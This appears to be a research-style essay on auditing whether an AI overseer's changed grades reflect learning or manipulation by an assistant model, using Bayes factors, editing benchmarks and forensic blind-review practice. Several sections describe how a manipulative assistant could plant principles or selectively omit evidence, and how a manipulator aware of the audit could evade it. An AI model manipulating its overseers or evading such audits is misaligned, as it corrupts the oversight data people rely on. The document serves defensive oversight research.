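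About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The two groups gave similar answers to the negative-control questions, which were about casual sex and illegal music downloads.

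The drop in purchases is about what the difference in opinion would predict. Suppose that 14% of students (43% minus 29%) had bought as much meat as everyone else, then changed their minds and stopped buying it. The share of purchases with meat would fall by 14%, from 52% to 45%. The calculation also works for a follow-up with 730 students, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). Agreement rose by 17 percentage points, from 37% to 54%, and the share of purchases with meat fell from 51% to 42%.

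This match may be a coincidence, and the totals would be the same if many students had each cut down a little. A separate test in the first study found no effect on behavior. When students received a $10 voucher for one restaurant, 10% of those who used it chose a vegetarian or vegan item, whichever article they had read.

If the argument about meat is sound, the students were right not to change their opinions about music downloads. Their opinions probably should also have changed on subjects such as leather or testing cosmetics on animals, where people also cause suffering for minor benefits. The questionnaires did not cover these, so an auditor could not tell whether the students had learned a principle about suffering or only a rule about meat.

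The charity article did not even change opinions on its own subject. Students who read it had slightly weaker plans to avoid luxuries than the meat group (−0.33 versus 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3). They may have reacted against the argument, or the article may have shown them more clearly how much they would have to give up.

Even when a change has the right scope, something other than the argument may have caused it. All the teaching assistants who led the first study's meat discussions were vegetarians. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, though his co-authors gave more credit to reason. In the follow-up, the students' opinions changed even though some of the assistants were not vegetarians. Showing half the students a film about factory farms had no detectable effect on their opinions.

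### Testing edited models for both kinds of error

Researchers who edit single facts in a language model have an advantage over auditors, because they choose the fact and can write down in advance what else the edit should change. They then check whether the edit failed to change facts that follow from it, or changed facts it should have left alone.

RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests for both. Suppose a researcher edits a model to add the fact that Lena has a brother named Karl. The benchmark's six criteria would apply as follows.

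| Criterion | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Karl's sister? | Changes to Lena |
| Compositionality I | What is the job of Lena's brother Karl? | Changes to Karl's job |
| Compositionality II | Who is the brother of the woman who wrote Lena's novel? | Changes to Karl |
| Subject aliasing | The original question, using Lena's nickname | Changes to Karl |
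| Preservation | Is Otto, her other brother, still her brother? | Stays the same |
| Relation specificity | Where was Lena born? | Stays the same |

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects, made in ordinary language models, which write one word after another, and in diffusion models, which start with blanks and can fill them in any order. Among the edits that took hold, preservation scores were all perfect. Relation specificity, the share of tests in which other facts about the same subject stayed the same, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 for the diffusion models and from 0.41 to 0.65 for the ordinary ones.

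These scores can't rank the models, because each score covers a different set of edits, and the number that took hold varied from 18 to 99. But the gap between the two criteria shows that an edit can leave one kind of neighboring fact untouched and disturb another, so an auditor needs more than one kind of "should not change" item.

A change can also be too narrow. Slocum and colleagues' direct edits, for example, mostly failed to change related answers. If an edited overseer identifies the migraine trial as fabricated but still recommends the drug, its change is too narrow, even for a correction about one trial.

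In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far damage spreads when researchers try to remove knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. For instance, removing knowledge of virology may damage a model's knowledge of allergies. They wrote 352,961 multiple-choice questions at different distances in meaning from 584 biology topics, then tested eight unlearning methods. With every method, accuracy fell most on questions close to the topic being removed and less on more distant ones.

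This smooth decline was a side effect of unlearning, since a model that forgets about viruses has learned nothing that should change its answers about allergies. As in the Quest case, an auditor could mistake the decline for good reasoning. The pattern of damage was nearly identical across four models, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest that it depends more on the unlearning method than on the model.

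*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) proposes a way to predict such ripple effects from how entangled facts are inside the model. An auditor could use these predictions to identify which verdicts an edit is likely to change, but not to decide which ones it should change.

### When a general lesson spreads slowly

A change can also look narrow because the auditor tested too early. The medical overseer may learn from an answer about cholesterol pills that a treatment can halve a risk and still help almost nobody, and correctly lower her grade for that answer. She may not realize for weeks that the same problem affects an answer about cancer screening.

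AGM does not allow for this delay, because it describes a perfect reasoner who draws every conclusion at once. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore interpreted its belief sets as what a person is committed to believing, which is more than she actually believes. The overseer is committed to regrading the screening answer as soon as she accepts the lesson, but she has to notice the connection before she can regrade it.

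Suppose the lesson applies to twenty answers, and each time she grades one of them, she has a 20% chance of noticing that the lesson applies to it. After she notices, she always grades that answer correctly.

| Times she has graded each answer since the lesson | Answers she grades correctly, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 20 |
| 5 | 13 of 20 |
| 10 | 18 of 20 |

The four answers she regrades first will probably be the ones most like the original example. An auditor who tested her only once, right after the exposure, would find a localized change and might restore the snapshot, which would erase a lesson she was still working out. If the change did spread later, that would not prove the lesson true, since a false one could spread just as gradually.

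Waiting also has a drawback, since a lesson can fade before it spreads. Carey and colleagues surveyed 2,002 of their participants again one to two months later. The effect on the belief about Maricopa had shrunk from 0.27 to 0.11, and there was still no sign of a wider change. Jalil and colleagues found that a class on the climate and health effects of meat reduced the share of economics students' purchases containing meat from 58% to 54%, but the share slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the year.

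The auditor can test the overseer soon after the exposure and again weeks later. In the later test, a random half of the items can include a reminder to consider whether anything she has read recently affects the answer. If the overseer's verdicts change only on those items, she probably remembered the lesson but didn't think to apply it unprompted. The reminder should not state the lesson, because that would teach it to her again.

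## How much does the spread of a change still tell an auditor?

Even when a test is well timed, either learning or manipulation could have produced the pattern an auditor sees. The pattern may still be some evidence of learning, just as wet streets are evidence of rain even though street cleaners also wet them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often it rains hard enough to wet the streets and how often the cleaners come. An auditor can use a similar calculation to decide how far to trust the coherence heuristic.

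### The weight of a localized change

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, a standard guide for statisticians, give the rule the auditor needs:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of manipulation before the auditor looks at the pattern, and the posterior odds are the odds after. For a localized change, the Bayes factor is the probability of such a change under manipulation divided by its probability under learning.

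Each of those probabilities is an average over different situations. Some manipulators target particular items, such as the answers about one drug, and others target a principle that covers many items. Let s be the share of manipulation that targets particular items. Some true lessons are also particular, such as that one trial was fabricated, while others are general, such as that halving a tiny risk helps almost nobody. Let t be the share of true lessons that are particular.

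Suppose that a localized change follows:

- 90% of the time when manipulation is aimed at particular items
- 10% of the time when manipulation is aimed at a principle
- 90% of the time when the overseer learns something particular
- 20% of the time when she learns something general, since she may be slow to see where it applies

The Bayes factor is then:

[0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)] / [0.9t + 0.2(1 − t)]

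If s is 0.7 and t is 0.2, the top is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, the bottom is 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34, and the factor is 1.9. For a broad change, the auditor can subtract each probability from 1, as long as every change is either localized or broad and coherent. That gives 0.34 / 0.66, or 0.52. (Some real changes are neither, such as those that skip the exposed items and appear only on related ones.)

The table gives the results for three combinations of s and t. A factor above 1 is evidence for manipulation, and a factor below 1 is evidence for learning. The percentages show how an auditor's initial 10% suspicion of manipulation changes.

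| Situation | Factor for localized change | Suspicion afterwards | Factor for broad change | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators mostly target items, and most lessons are general (s = 0.7, t = 0.2) | 1.9 | 18% | 0.52 | 5% |
| Manipulators mostly target items, and half of lessons are general (s = 0.7, t = 0.5) | 1.2 | 12% | 0.76 | 8% |
| Manipulators mostly target principles, and half of lessons are general (s = 0.1, t = 0.5) | 0.33 | 4% | 1.8 | 17% |

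The heuristic works best when manipulators target items and lessons are general, but even then a localized change raises the auditor's suspicion only from 10% to 18%. Kass and Raftery describe a factor between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention", and a factor between 3 and 20 as positive evidence. Only one result in the table reaches the higher category, and it contradicts the heuristic, because a localized change is about three times as likely under learning as under manipulation when manipulators mostly target principles.

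With these rates, a localized change points to manipulation only if s is greater than 0.125 + 0.875t. For example, if half of all true lessons are particular, more than 56% of manipulation would have to target particular items. The factor is at most 4.5, which it reaches when all manipulation targets particular items and every true lesson is general.

An auditor who doesn't know s and t learns even less from the spread of a change. Suppose they think s is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.1, and t is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. Averaged over these possibilities, the probability of a localized change is 0.42 under manipulation and 0.445 under learning. The factor is 0.94, so the auditor should hardly change their mind.

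### Where could real rates come from?

All these rates are invented. The formula shows which quantities matter, but measuring them would require experiments that expose overseers to both true and false lessons and count how often the resulting change stays local in each case.

The closest data on people come from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which chatbots argued for and against conspiracy theories. Researchers could use a similar design to estimate how often true and false persuasion spread, if they added a group with no persuasion and asked about a range of specific theories. They would also have to classify each person's change as localized or broad, because an average doesn't show how many people changed in each way. The fact-checking experiment in Arizona could help with particular lessons, though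 one correction about one county is a small sample of what a person might learn.

The rates would be easier to estimate for AI overseers. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in a model and tested how far each one spread. A researcher could repeat this with true facts that the model doesn't know and that have as many implications as the false ones. The reward-model experiment by Puri and Prakash could include a sound general lesson about medical advice alongside the harmful one. Researchers can copy a model as many times as their budget allows, so a few hundred training runs could provide a usable estimate of all four rates.

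Estimating s is harder. It depends on what manipulators choose to target, and they can choose differently once they know how auditors work.

### A manipulator who knows the test

A manipulator who learns that an auditor relies on the coherence heuristic will stop telling the overseer that one drug is safe and start promoting a principle that makes many drugs look safe. If every manipulator does this, s falls to zero. With t at 0.5, the factor for a localized change falls to 0.1 / 0.55, or 0.18, so the changes the auditor rejects are now mostly genuine lessons.

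If the auditor became suspicious of broad change instead, manipulators could go back to targeting particular items. A patient manipulator would do best to target a mix of items and principles. If half of true lessons are particular, she can target items 56% of the time and principles 44%. Manipulation and learning then produce localized change equally often, so the Bayes factor is 1 for both localized and broad change, and no rule based on the pattern alone can help the auditor. With the rates used here, such a mixture exists for any value of t.

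A system can come to spread its influence across an overseer's verdicts without knowing about the audit. If developers discard every version of a model whose overseers show localized changes, the remaining versions will tend to be the ones whose influence spreads, even if nobody intends this.

Using the pattern for more important decisions may also make it less reliable. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can game a test. As the stakes rise, or as gaming becomes easier, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about how they would naturally act. The pattern may therefore be more reliable in an audit that only informs a research report than in one that decides whether a company can release its product.

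### When cheating costs more than honesty

A broad change in an overseer's verdicts is still informative if it is harder for a manipulator to produce than for an honest assistant. This idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked why employers pay educated workers more even when their education taught them nothing useful for the job.

The main example in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) has some workers who produce 1 unit of value, others who produce 2, and an employer who can't tell them apart. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones, who find studying easier, only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level earns a worker 1 extra unit.

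- A less productive worker has to spend y*, which isn't worthwhile if y* is more than 1.
- A more productive worker has to spend y*/2, which is worthwhile if y* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. But if studying were equally easy for everyone, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from an applicant's education.

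Language models have caused something like this in hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for short coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a written proposal with each bid. Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job. Once a model could write a tailored proposal in seconds, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

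Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site before and after it introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a reply fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them from those written with it. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which are based on past jobs and harder to fake, rose by 22%.

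A broad and coherent change in an overseer's verdicts is evidence of genuine learning only as long as it is hard to fake. Someone can already produce such a change with little effort by planting one principle in a person or training a model on narrow bad advice.

Research on animal signals suggests that auditors would gain nothing merely by making broad change harder for everyone, including honest assistants, for example by accepting it only after weeks of argument. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) showed mathematically that honest signals can place no burden on the sender, or even benefit it, although biologists long thought that a signal such as a male bird's display had to be wasteful to be honest. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) likewise attributes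 honesty to what a signaller could lose by cheating.

The auditor can make cheating harder by choosing test items on which a false principle gives an answer that almost anyone would recognize as bad. Such items don't put an honest assistant at a disadvantage. For the wish principle, one such item is a delirious patient who wants to walk out of the hospital at night. If the overseer now approves of letting him go, the auditor has found the fault in the principle. A manipulator could avoid this by teaching her an exception for delirious patients, but the principle would then be closer to the truth and do less harm.

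This works only if the principle has some consequences that people can recognize as wrong. A manipulator could look for a principle whose bad consequences are all in areas where nobody knows the right answer, and those may be the areas where developers most need an overseer's judgment.

### Comparing the change with its expected scope

The auditor usually knows what the overseer saw, which the coherence heuristic ignores. If the auditor can read the exposure, they can judge whether its lesson is particular instead of guessing how many lessons in general are. They can then compare the spread of the change with the scope they would expect from that lesson.

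Suppose the exposure concerned a single fact and the overseer's verdicts then changed broadly. The earlier calculation assumed that a particular lesson stays local 90% of the time, so the probability of broad change under learning is 0.1. The probability under manipulation is higher, say 0.4, because a manipulator may use the fact to change the overseer's general attitude. The Bayes factor for manipulation is therefore 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, which raises a suspicion of 10% to about 31% (odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9).

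An auditor who saw the same broad change without reading the exposure would have become less suspicious. With s at 0.7 and t at 0.5, their suspicion would have fallen from 10% to 8%. Knowing what the overseer read reverses the meaning of the broad change and makes it much stronger evidence. It also alters the meaning of a localized change, which would have a factor of 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67, and would lower the suspicion from 10% to 7%.

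A 31% chance that the grades were manipulated is far from proof, but an auditor may not need proof to leave them out of a training set. Kass and Raftery cite a proposal that forensic evidence alone should convict someone only if it makes the odds of guilt at least 1,000 to 1. Leaving out grades is a much less serious step than convicting someone, so it can rest on weaker evidence. If training on manipulated grades does four times as much harm as discarding good ones, the auditor should leave the grades out whenever the chance of manipulation exceeds 20%.

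The spread of a change is weaker evidence when the exposure supports a general lesson. Broad change would then have a probability of 0.8 under learning and perhaps 0.9 under manipulation aimed at a principle, which favors manipulation by a factor of only about 1.1. The probabilities are close because an overseer who believes a principle should apply it broadly, whether it is true or false.

The auditor therefore has to base the expected scope on the evidence the overseer received, not on the conclusion the assistant drew from it. In the wish case, the assistant drew a conclusion about every patient who has expressed a wish from stories about patients who wanted to leave hospital early. If the stories are all true, they may justify different grades for answers about leaving hospital, at least where the patient can decide for herself. But they provide almost no evidence about whether someone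 with diabetes can safely stop taking insulin.

As in the tests of edited models, the auditor should look for verdicts that changed without a reason and verdicts that should have changed but didn't.

### Who decides what the scope is?

Somebody has to decide which verdicts the evidence bears on, and that person may have been persuaded too. The overseer is the worst choice, because if she has accepted the wish principle, she will honestly report that it applies to insulin. An auditor who has read the whole conversation has seen the same stories and arguments, and may find them just as convincing.

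Suppose there is a 30% chance that a manipulative assistant has also influenced the person judging the scope, who then accepts any change as reasonable. The probability that manipulation produces a change this person flags as too broad falls from 40% to 28% (0.4 × 0.7). The Bayes factor falls from 4 to 2.8, so a flag raises a 10% suspicion of manipulation to 24% instead of 31%.

Honest judges can also disagree about the scope of a change. One doctor may think a fabricated trial reflects badly on every drug from the same company, while another thinks it reflects only on the researchers. An auditor can measure this disagreement by asking two people to define the scope separately. If they disagree about half the items, the auditor should leave those items out of the comparison or give them little weight.

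As with the sorting of test items, the auditor should have a written scope, with a reason for each class of item, before anyone sees the second round of verdicts. The scope should also include how far the grades should move, since one fabricated trial should lower trust in other trials only slightly.

These precautions make the comparison more reliable, but it is still only one piece of evidence. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models hiring with AI help and finds that a second signal gives employers another way to tell applicants apart if AI can't easily substitute for that signal. An auditor can similarly add checks that don't depend on the pattern of verdicts.

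### Giving the evidence to an unexposed reader

One such check needs a reader who has never talked to the assistant. The auditor asks her to grade the test items, gives her the evidence the overseer received but not the assistant's arguments or the overseer's verdicts, and then asks her to grade the items again. If her grades change about as much as the overseer's did, the evidence can account for the change. If they barely change, something else in the conversation probably affected the overseer.

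If the overseer is an AI, a copy saved before the exposure can be the reader. The copy starts with the same tendencies as the overseer, so any difference between the two must come from what they read or from random variation. A different model is also useful as a reader, because the copy shares the overseer's blind spots.

Forensic laboratories have experience with this kind of check, and with what happens when it isn't blind. In *linear sequential unmasking*, an examiner studies the evidence from a crime before learning about the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved toward this approach partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American lawyer. An official review found that circular reasoning had played a part in the error. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a later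 version, in which examiners begin with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. For instance, a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing a sample of the suspect's writing.

In an audit, the reader should therefore see test results and trial reports before any summary, and should never learn which way the overseer's verdicts moved. Evidence on firearm examiners suggests that the second rule matters. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports that a second examiner's odds of disagreeing with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher status. Only one study has tested this for firearms, but its result is a good reason not to tell a junior doctor what a senior colleague decided.

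Even a blind reader misses some errors. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* studied cases where examiners had wrongly concluded that two prints came from different people. Its estimates imply that an independent examiner would have contradicted 81% of these errors and repeated the other 19%. Part of the benefit arose because a few examiners made a large share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be more skilled.

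Fingerprints are very different from medical advice, but these figures can illustrate how much a reader might add to an auditor's evidence. Suppose the reader contradicts 81% of manipulated changes and 10% of genuine ones (the second rate is invented). Her disagreement would have a Bayes factor of 8.1 for manipulation, and her agreement would have one of 0.21. An auditor who had come to see a 31% chance of manipulation would raise it to 78% if the reader disagreed with the overseer and lower it to 9% if she agreed.

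The auditor can multiply the factors like this only if the checks are independent, given whether manipulation took place. They often aren't. If the assistant picked three favorable reports out of thirty and the reader sees the same three, they will mislead her just as they misled the overseer, and her agreement will add no independent evidence. The auditor can reduce this problem by asking her, or another reader, to search for evidence independently.

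Trusting the reader too much is also a danger. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, discussing whether AI systems should learn values from idealized humans kept in safe and familiar surroundings, doubted that such people would judge better than real people in the situation. Shah gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought that waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners. Hitchens already knew that it was very unpleasant, but he quickly changed his mind when he agreed to undergo it himself.

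Wei Dai, who made the proposal, replied that idealized people could choose to have such experiences once they were ready for them, and Shah withdrew the objection. The reply doesn't fully answer the objection for an unexposed reader in an audit, because the auditor has deliberately kept her away from the experience. An overseer who has spent a month reading letters from patients may have learned something that a summary of the same letters can't convey. When the overseer and the reader disagree, the auditor should find out why before deciding that the overseer is wrong. One way is to let the reader go through the original material gradually, without the assistant, and see whether her verdicts begin to change.

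### Checking the claims and what the assistant left out

The auditor can also check what the assistant said. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, each conversation contained about a dozen factual claims that were specific enough to check and mattered to the theory. An AI fact-checker rated them all. The table shows how many it rated false and how many times more common false claims were when the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory.

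| Chatbot | False claims when arguing for a theory | False claims when arguing against one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained to refuse less | 26.5% | 11.8% | 2.2 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 22.8% | 4.5% | 5.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | 4.0% | 1.5 |

If an auditor picks one claim at random and finds it false, the ratio is the Bayes factor for the hypothesis that the chatbot was promoting a conspiracy theory. For ordinary GPT-4o, one false claim is stronger evidence than any pattern of verdicts considered so far. A second false claim from the same conversation adds less, because a chatbot that makes up one fact is likely to make up others.

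When the chatbot had to be accurate, the ratio fell to 1.5, so fact-checking loses most of its value against a manipulator who uses only true claims. Asking the overseer whether the assistant seemed fair may not help either, because people in the experiment with the less restricted chatbot rated it about equally unbiased whichever side it argued for.

The auditor therefore has to look for omissions. If the assistant searched for evidence, a log of its searches shows how many reports it found and how many it passed on to the overseer. If there is no log, someone else can run a similar search and compare the results with what the overseer received.

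Every summary leaves things out, so a single omission proves little. A record of many conversations is more revealing. Suppose an honest assistant's important omissions are equally likely to favor either side of a question. Out of ten such omissions, at least nine would favor the same side only about 2% of the time. But one side may have better evidence, so the auditor should count only omissions that an informed reader would have wanted to know about.

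### Disclosure, correction and a later retest

After these checks, the auditor can tell the overseer about any goal the assistant had, correct its false claims, supply the evidence it left out, and then see which verdicts she keeps. Correction more than reversed the increase in belief in the false conspiracy theories, which suggests that it can reveal changes that rested on invented evidence.

A warning about an assistant can also make people reject true things it told them. To measure this, the auditor can give the same kind of warning after some conversations in which the assistant is known to have been honest. If the overseer abandons those lessons just as readily, she is reacting to the warning, and her change of mind reveals little about the evidence. The auditor should also supply the missing evidence before the warning, with a round of grading in between, to separate their effects.

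The auditor should then test her again weeks later, because some changes are just noise. When the fingerprint examiners looked at the same prints again after several months, they did not repeat 70% of the errors described above. An independent examiner would have contradicted 81% of them. The examiners' own figure may be lower because people tend to repeat their own mistakes. Their difficulty ratings did not predict well which errors they would repeat, so an auditor can't safely limit the retest to items the overseer found hard.

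A change that disappears at the retest was probably noise or a passing impression, and the auditor can ignore it. A change that lasts could still be either learning or manipulation, since false beliefs can last too. So the retest is most useful for deciding which changes are worth examining with the other checks.

An organization can build some of these checks into ordinary work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree, and that someone review a sample of their agreements. The early judgments give an auditor new snapshots every day. The written reasons help with scope, because an overseer who explains why she approved one answer also indicates which others she should approve.

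### Running the checks on both medical cases

In the trial case, the medical overseer's grades fell only for the migraine drug. In the wish case, her grades changed on insulin and antibiotics as well as on leaving hospital. Suppose the checks on these two cases turn out as follows.

| Check | Trial case | Wish case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scope, written beforehand | Answers recommending the migraine drug. The change matches. | Answers about leaving hospital, for patients who can decide for themselves. The change goes much further. |
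| Unexposed reader | Also stops approving the drug. | Becomes slightly more favorable to patients who want to leave hospital, and changes nothing else. |
| Claims and omissions | The journal confirms the fraud, and a new search finds no other trial of the drug. | The stories are true, but the assistant left out patients who were delirious or who came back seriously ill. |
| Disclosure and correction | Her grades for the drug stay low. | She restores her old grades on insulin and antibiotics, but still gives more weight to the wishes of patients who want to go home. |
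| Retest after a month | No further change. | No further change. |

Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion in each case and uses the invented rates from above to update first on the scope of the change, then on the unexposed reader's verdict. In the trial case, the localized change lowers the suspicion to 7%, and the reader's agreement lowers it to about 1.5%. In the wish case, the broad change raises it to 31%, and the reader's disagreement raises it to 78%.

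The trial case would be harder if the accusation of fraud were false. A rival drug company could use an assistant to accuse honest researchers and show the overseer a forged report of an investigation. Her grades would fall only for the migraine drug, as expected if the fraud were real. An unexposed reader who saw the forged report would agree with her. Only the call to the journal would reveal the problem, so an auditor can't safely skip checking the claims, even when the change closely matches the expected scope.

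The wish case is also difficult because it is partly about values. Two unexposed readers might disagree about how much risk a patient should be free to take, even if both had all the evidence. The auditor could use several readers who disagree about this. If none of them changes their grades on insulin after reading the stories, their different values are unlikely to be the reason.

The auditor can also accept some of the overseer's new verdicts and reject others. In the trial case, her new grades for the migraine drug can go into training. In the wish case, the auditor can keep the modest change on leaving hospital, which the reader shared and which remained after the correction. The grades the overseer gave on insulin and antibiotics before the correction should stay out of the training data.
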